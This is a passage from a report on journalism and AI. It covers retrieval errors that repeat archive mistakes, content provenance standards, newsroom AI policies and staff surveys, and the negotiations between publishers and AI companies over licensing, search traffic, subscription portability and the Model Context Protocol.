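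RAG reduces the risk that a model will invent an answer, but it cannot correct a mistake in the archive. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI-written summary of a council meeting that gives the new bus fare as 90 pesos, when the council approved 60, and no editor notices. A month later, a reader asks the paper's chatbot what the bus costs. The software searches for passages about bus fares and ranks the faulty summary first because its wording is closest to the question. It copies the passage into the prompt, and the model, instructed to rely on the supplied text, answers "90 pesos" and links to the summary. Every step has worked as designed, but the answer is wrong, and a reader who follows the link will find the same wrong number.

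Participants in Buenos Aires called such errors "second-hand hallucinations" and wanted people to keep checking for them in RAG systems. An archive can also be accurate but out of date. Fávero gave the example of a question about deaths in a war that Aos Fatos covered only occasionally. His team programmed the bot to give the dates of its information.

Outside research supports the method, with similar reservations. Chatbots were better at checking claims from the US site PolitiFact when they had a curated database of evidence, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Someone has to keep such a database current and decide what to do when the evidence conflicts. Most of the claims tested were old, so the chatbots might do worse on breaking news.

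### Proving what is real

The Buenos Aires participants agreed that software for detecting fakes would not be enough. A detector estimates whether a picture or recording looks AI-made, and forgers can keep adjusting their work until it passes. Detection is also of limited help against the liar's dividend, where people dismiss genuine footage as fake and a newsroom has to defend it. Participants wanted newsrooms to protect authentic reporting, expose manipulation when it appeared and teach the public what AI can do, but they did not think journalists should have to rule on every piece of content.

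This led them to provenance, which is verifiable information about where a piece of content came from and how it was changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a record to each file, showing which device or software made it and what edits followed. It also adds a short code calculated from the file's contents and signs the record digitally. Anyone can later use software to recalculate the code and check the signature. If someone has altered the file without recording the change, the codes will not match.

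A valid signature shows where a file came from, but a signed photograph can still show a staged event. The signature can also be lost when someone takes a screenshot or a website strips it out, so a missing signature does not prove that a picture is fake. The standard is therefore most useful to a newsroom that wants to prove its own material is genuine. Some newsrooms were also taking simpler precautions, such as filming events from several angles and keeping the original files, with timestamps, in a secure archive.

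Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights organisation WITNESS, wanted technical standards and regulation for provenance within two years. He also wanted people from many countries to help write them, so that governments could not use the system for surveillance or censorship. For example, someone who films police violence could be in danger if the file's provenance record includes their name.

### A regional model

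Many AI models work poorly in Latin America's smaller languages and dialects. El Surti, an outlet in Paraguay, has worked on projects in Guaraní, one of the country's main languages, which global models handle badly. Participants saw LATAM GPT, an open language model meant to reflect Latin American languages and contexts, as a broader solution. Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, leads the project with more than 30 institutions from the region. Supporters also hoped a shared model would give Latin America more bargaining power with companies such as OpenAI and Google.

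In January 2026, Auyanet Torres was still describing LATAM GPT mainly by its aims. The project included open datasets and tests for comparing models, but he gave no example of a newsroom using it, and all the chatbots and assistants in his report came from individual newsrooms. The bargaining argument depends on the model being good enough to be a real alternative.

### Policies on paper

Auyanet Torres cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey to show that journalists' use of AI had outpaced newsroom rules. More than 80% of the journalists surveyed used AI, but only 13% said their newsroom had a formal policy. The sample is a weak basis for general claims. *Journalism in the AI era* (Radcliffe, 2025) reports that the foundation emailed former students of its training courses and received 221 complete responses from 76 countries and territories. Radcliffe acknowledges that the sample is not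 representative and that people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

The questionnaire asked whether a company had a "published policy", so someone whose newsroom had only internal rules might have answered no. Auyanet Torres writes that the 80% use AI "in their daily work", but only about half of them used it every day. The survey dates from October and November 2024, almost a year before the Buenos Aires meeting. CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, says the share of newsrooms without a policy has almost certainly changed since then.

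CNTI found that the policies that do exist tend to set out principles and values but offer little practical guidance. They rarely cover how to choose an outside supplier's tool, even though the tool's algorithms may subtly affect editorial decisions. Ingram's rule of thumb about knowing what informs a tool seems to have been harder to follow than to endorse.

### What staff said

The speakers at Aspen Digital's meetings were mostly managers and specialists. Journalists gave a rather different picture in *Apuntes para una regulación de la inteligencia artificial en los medios* (2026), which Germany's Heinrich Böll Foundation produced with Argentine press unions. The unions surveyed 56 media workers between December 2025 and January 2026, and about 40 of them used AI. The results are only a rough guide, because the unions did not select participants at random and are campaigning for regulation.

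Of the AI users, 40% were producing more than before, and several said they now wrote twice as many articles. Only 15% felt they were working less, while 27.5% felt they were working more. This seems at odds with the hope, common among executives in London, that AI would free journalists for deeper reporting. About 35% had argued with colleagues over AI, including about errors, fact-checking or replacing people, and 70% said there was no clear policy on human supervision of AI output.

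Some of the results were good for the managers. About 44% thought AI had improved the quality of their work, and only 13% thought AI had made it worse. One journalist used AI as an editor because the human editors were too busy to catch typing errors.

75% of respondents said their employers had not begun to assess performance since adopting AI. But a worker at Infobae said the company had introduced a "productivity table", mainly for writers. Morales had credited the company's AI with a 35% rise in newsroom productivity. He and the worker may well be describing the same change, which people see differently when their own output is in the table.

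In the United States the disagreement has led to arbitration and a strike. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico, one of Ingram's model cases, had deployed two AI products without giving its union enough notice, Aspen Digital reported in its newsletter. By May 2026 Politico had withdrawn both, calling it a business decision and saying that newer technology had overtaken them. In April about 150 staff at the investigative outlet ProPublica held the first strike at a major US news organisation in which AI was a central issue. They disagreed with management about who decides how the newsroom uses AI. The NewsGuild, the main US journalists' union, had AI clauses in 74 of its 283 contracts by mid-2026.

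## What do publishers and AI companies want from each other?

AI companies train models on news articles, and their chatbots and search engines look up recent articles to answer questions. Publishers object to both uses, but the answers do more immediate damage to their income. Someone who asks Google whether the council approved a new stadium may read the answer at the top of the page, drawn from a local paper's story, and never open the story. The paper then can't show that reader advertising or try to sell them a subscription.

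Publishers lose direct contact with their audiences when another company's product delivers the news, a problem the industry calls disintermediation. It started long before ChatGPT. According to Simon, Ezra Eeman of the Dutch broadcaster NPO told the London meeting that publishers once controlled both the making and the distribution of journalism, but app stores, social networks and cloud companies had since taken over much of the distribution. Chatbots go further than search engines used to, because they can supply the substance of a story rather than little more than a link.

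### Why copyright covers only part of the problem

Copyright protects the wording of a news report but not the facts in it. Suppose a reporter spends four months in court archives and finds that a hospital concealed a series of deaths. Nobody may copy her article without permission, but anyone may report the finding in their own words. Rival newspapers have always done this. A chatbot can do it within seconds for everyone who asks, though only her paper has paid for her work. Sam Feist, head of the public affairs broadcaster C-SPAN, said at Los Altos that journalism's value is "in discovering the fact", according to Aspen Digital.

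Lawsuits partly avoid this limit, because a company has to copy an article before it can train a model on it or use it in an answer. More than a dozen publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over both uses, according to Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits*. AI companies have often defended such copying as fair use, a US doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission and is applied by courts case by case. Critics find that defence less convincing now that the companies sell products built on the material.

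### Positions from 2024 to 2025

In 2024 some publishers were suing AI companies and others were signing licences with them. Those who signed told Ingram that they wanted a say in how AI products credited their work, and a chance to learn about the technology. Those who sued wanted to establish a fair price. Early signers risked selling too cheaply, since nobody knew the market price, while those who held out risked missing the period when AI companies were willing to pay. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that some experts in the discussions thought the lawsuits were much less likely to succeed than many publishers hoped.

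Publishers might have strengthened their position by bargaining together, as the music industry had done. But US media companies feared this would break antitrust law, and a bill to exempt newspapers had failed in Congress.

At the London meeting in March 2025, Danielle Coffey, head of the News/Media Alliance, a US publishers' association, argued against opt-out rules, which let an AI company use any article unless the publisher objects. Publishers usually object through robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. Coffey said that AI companies often ignored these files, and that companies claiming to respect them could still get the same pages from someone else's crawler. She favoured lawsuits and voluntary collective licensing.

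Madhav Chinnappa of the company Human Native AI wanted a managed marketplace where AI developers could buy from rights holders. He said developers had different needs and some might pay, but they struggled to get clean, well-structured data. Simon objected that this did not deal with companies that had plainly taken material without permission. Coffey's point about crawlers also applies to a marketplace, since few companies will pay for material they can easily take.

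The British government favoured an opt-out exception at the time, but in March 2026 it said this was no longer its preferred option and did not settle on an alternative.

In Buenos Aires that October, the discussion centred on a framework from ADEPA, an association of Argentine news organisations. It calls for consent, compensation and citation. Consent would let publishers decide when and how AI companies use their archives. Compensation would give publishers a share of the value, and citation would keep their names visible and send readers to the original story. Some participants added accuracy, because an AI product can distort an article even when the company behind the product has paid to use the article.

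Auyanet Torres found some publishers negotiating licences while preparing to sue. A lawsuit can also lead to a deal. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial agreement, according to Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*. Smaller publications had less leverage, and some accepted tools, design help or training instead of money. Auyanet Torres gives the example of El Comercio's partnership with the AI search company Perplexity. In February 2026 Aspen Digital still described small and mid-sized outlets as mostly waiting while large publishers sued or signed deals.

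### What happened to the traffic

Ingram's report cited an estimate by the research firm Gartner that Google search traffic would fall 25% by 2026. Gartner's forecast was about search engine volume, which is how much people search, not how many readers search engines send to publishers.

By October 2026 Google's referrals to publishers were down 33% globally, according to Reuters Institute figures in The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). This fall is bigger than the one in Ingram's report, but it does not prove Gartner right. People may be searching as much as ever but clicking less because the answer is already on the search page. Publishers expected to lose more than 40% of their search traffic over the next three years.

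Losing search traffic hurts some publishers more than others. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, told Aspen Digital that the magazine had lost search traffic but was gaining as many subscribers from search as before. Google still sent it people who searched for "Atlantic coverage of Iran", but the magazine lost those who asked what had happened in Iran that day. A local paper that few people search for by name cannot count on search to keep bringing in subscribers this way.

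Publishers can block many AI crawlers, but blocking Google's also removes them from search results, because Google uses the same crawler for search and AI. Neil Vogel, head of the publisher People Inc., called this an "abuse of market power" in Axios' *AI is the biggest threat to media — and the biggest buyer* (2026). British regulators won publishers a way to opt out of Google's AI summaries, but as of July 2026 none had used it. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would block AI training and AI agent crawlers by default on pages with advertising, while still admitting search crawlers. This put pressure on Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI.

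### The Los Altos meeting

More than 30 executives met in Los Altos in July 2026. Schiller told them that the current relationship between news and AI was unsustainable and that separate deals would not fix it. Comments could be made public, but Aspen Digital needed permission to name the speaker.

Mitali Mukherjee, director of the Reuters Institute, presented its latest survey of nearly 100,000 people in 48 countries. Weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%, and was close to 20% among people aged 18 to 24. The 10% covers only standalone chatbots, not AI summaries above search results. Chatbot users particularly liked being able to ask follow-up questions. Trust in news averaged 37%, the lowest the institute has recorded, and was lower still for news found through chatbots and social media.

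Sarah Adler Hartman of *The Texas Tribune* said that people keep using sources they distrust. If she is right, publishers cannot just wait for readers to tire of unreliable chatbots and come back.

Participants named several other barriers. Kevin Delaney of *The San Francisco Standard* said that AI companies were capturing nearly all the value of original reporting and would eventually weaken the supply of reporting that their own systems need. But weaker journalism would hurt every AI company, so no single one has a strong reason to pay to prevent it. It was also hard to get engineers' time for work on quality information inside technology companies. Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press said that companies were redesigning the internet for machines, and that small publishers might not be able to afford the new infrastructure or negotiate terms.

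The publishers' clearest request was for data. "We are operating in the dark here," said Kristin Heitmann, chief revenue officer of the Associated Press. Publishers wanted to know which kinds of questions their reporting helps to answer, how AI products display or combine it, and whether users then look for more. A newspaper can see which headline brought a reader to its own website and where the reader left, but it usually has no such data from a chatbot.

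Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, replied that publishers talked too much about what they had lost and should say which products and reader relationships they wanted AI systems to support. He was speaking for himself, not OpenAI. He also said that the internet, search and social media had begun to cut out news organizations as intermediaries years before AI.

Rubin's request is reasonable, since a company cannot build "fair treatment". But publishers can't design a product for chatbot users without knowing what those users ask, and the AI companies have that information. Several publishers gave him specifics. Tyson Evans of ProPublica suggested access for subscribers and clearer routes into publishers' own products, and Rebecca Grossman-Cohen of *The New York Times* wanted the publisher's identity to stay visible.

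Staff at other technology companies were interested in narrower projects. Sarah Pollack of Anthropic offered to help publishers learn about the company's tools for studying how people use its chatbot, Claude, to find information. Hartman and Sisi Wei of CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, suggested asking about schools and public services, which people may not think of as news. Kristina Anderson of Google asked what an experience deeper than a summary might look like.

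Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said that broad demand for paid news was limited, and that a more credible early market was for high-value information suited to a particular job or product. Another technology participant thought the buyer might often be a company that builds an application on top of a model, rather than the model's developer. A specialist publisher such as Politico could do well there, but it is hard to see who would pay for coverage of a town council.

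Sam Gregory of WITNESS warned that many of the proposed solutions were being designed around major publishers. He said community media, citizen journalists and small outlets in the Global South could disappear inside generic AI answers. His warning applies to the most developed proposal of the day.

### Subscription portability

Francesca Barber of Politico proposed letting people use their existing news subscriptions inside an AI product. Participants did not settle on a technical design, but it would probably resemble the way people already link one online account to another.

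For example, a subscriber to a regional newspaper could select the paper in her chatbot's settings. The chatbot would send her to the paper's own login page to sign in, so it would not receive her password. The paper would then confirm that she is a subscriber and give the chatbot a digital key linked to her account.

A week later she asks the chatbot why her electricity bill has gone up. The software identifies the paper as a possible source, sends it a request with the key, and receives two subscriber-only articles. It combines them with other sources in an answer that names the paper and links to its app.

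The paper learns that this subscriber's chatbot requested those two articles, and when. If she follows the link, the paper can also see what she reads next. The AI company knows what she asked, how much of the answer came from the paper's reporting, and whether she asked a follow-up question, but the paper doesn't learn any of this unless their contract provides for it.

The paper also doesn't control whether the chatbot consults it, how the chatbot words the paper's findings, or how prominently the paper's name appears. The AI company could redesign the product next month and drop the link. Grossman-Cohen, who supported the idea, asked how a publisher could build lasting value if the whole exchange took place in someone else's product.

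Portability would give existing subscribers a reason to keep paying, but it would do much less to help publishers find new ones. Hartman and Kathleen Hennessey of the *Minnesota Star Tribune* worried that people who start and finish their search elsewhere may never discover a publisher. Outlets that do not sell subscriptions would gain little.

### Model Context Protocol

Lara Cohen of Cloudflare suggested the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as one way for AI agents to access news with permission. MCP is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools.

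A publisher that uses MCP runs a server that lists what an agent can do there, such as search the archive or fetch an article. The agent picks an action and sends a request in the standard format. The server can then check whether the agent has permission, return the material and record the request. A scraper downloads web pages, and the publisher may not know who took them or why. In the electricity example, the chatbot could use MCP to request the two articles.

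A shared standard also saves publishers from building a separate connection for every AI product. But MCP does not set a price or stop anyone from scraping a publisher's public website, so publishers would still need to block unwanted crawlers. Cloudflare offers such blocking, so it has an interest in the outcome.

Copyright does not protect facts, but publishers could still charge for access to them by contract. This works best for specialised data that nobody else has, because the advantage ends once another outlet reports the same fact.

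### The closing offers

At the end of the day Schiller summarised what some of the technology representatives had offered:

- to work with publishers on specific questions for user research
- to help publishers define the products and audience relationships they want
- to explore what data they could share and which experiments would be most useful
- to continue working with local news organisations

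Aspen Digital's report calls these offers "commitments" at one point, but it does not tie any of them to a named company, a budget or a deadline. A company could explore data sharing, decide against it and still have kept its word. Research by Columbia University's Tow Center gives some reason to doubt that companies will act voluntarily. A former platform executive told its researchers that "Big Tech only moves with a gun to its head," according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

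The most concrete next step was a proposal for a smaller working group on data, in which publishers and technology companies would define what information publishers need, what the companies can realistically provide, and in what form.

### Since August 2026

Aspen Digital has not publicly announced the working group. Its August newsletter promoted the full report on the meeting but didn't mention a working group, and neither did the recent posts on its blog in early December. The group could be meeting privately.

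Publishers have meanwhile started to organise the data themselves. In June A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of *The New York Times*, complained that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" towards AI companies, according to the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*. In October his paper joined SPUR, a coalition British publishers formed to set standards for how AI companies use news. SPUR now has more than 80 members, including the Associated Press, in over 20 countries.

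*New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that SPUR wants common standards for licensing deals. The coalition is also developing a technical standard that would show publishers when an AI system takes their content and what happens to it afterwards. This is close to what publishers requested at Los Altos, but most of the information is inside the AI companies' systems, so publishers will learn little unless those companies adopt the standard.

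In London, Coffey had recommended collective licensing. In November, Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search, according to Guaglione (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*. Yahoo does not develop any of the leading AI models, so the deal is limited evidence of whether the companies that do will pay publishers.

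In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, Pachal (2026) argues that a market for news in AI answers is forming but that buyers still set the price. Brokers scrape and resell articles in a trade worth an estimated $1 billion, but newsrooms receive hardly any of that money. AI companies that can buy from a broker have less reason to pay the publisher, much as Coffey warned in 2025.

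Politico has started work on something related to Barber's proposal. She told Aspen Digital in August that some subscribers, especially in Europe, wanted Politico's reporting inside the software they already use for work, and that Politico was building ways to deliver it there. These subscribers are professionals who pay for policy information, the kind of specialised market Badanes described.
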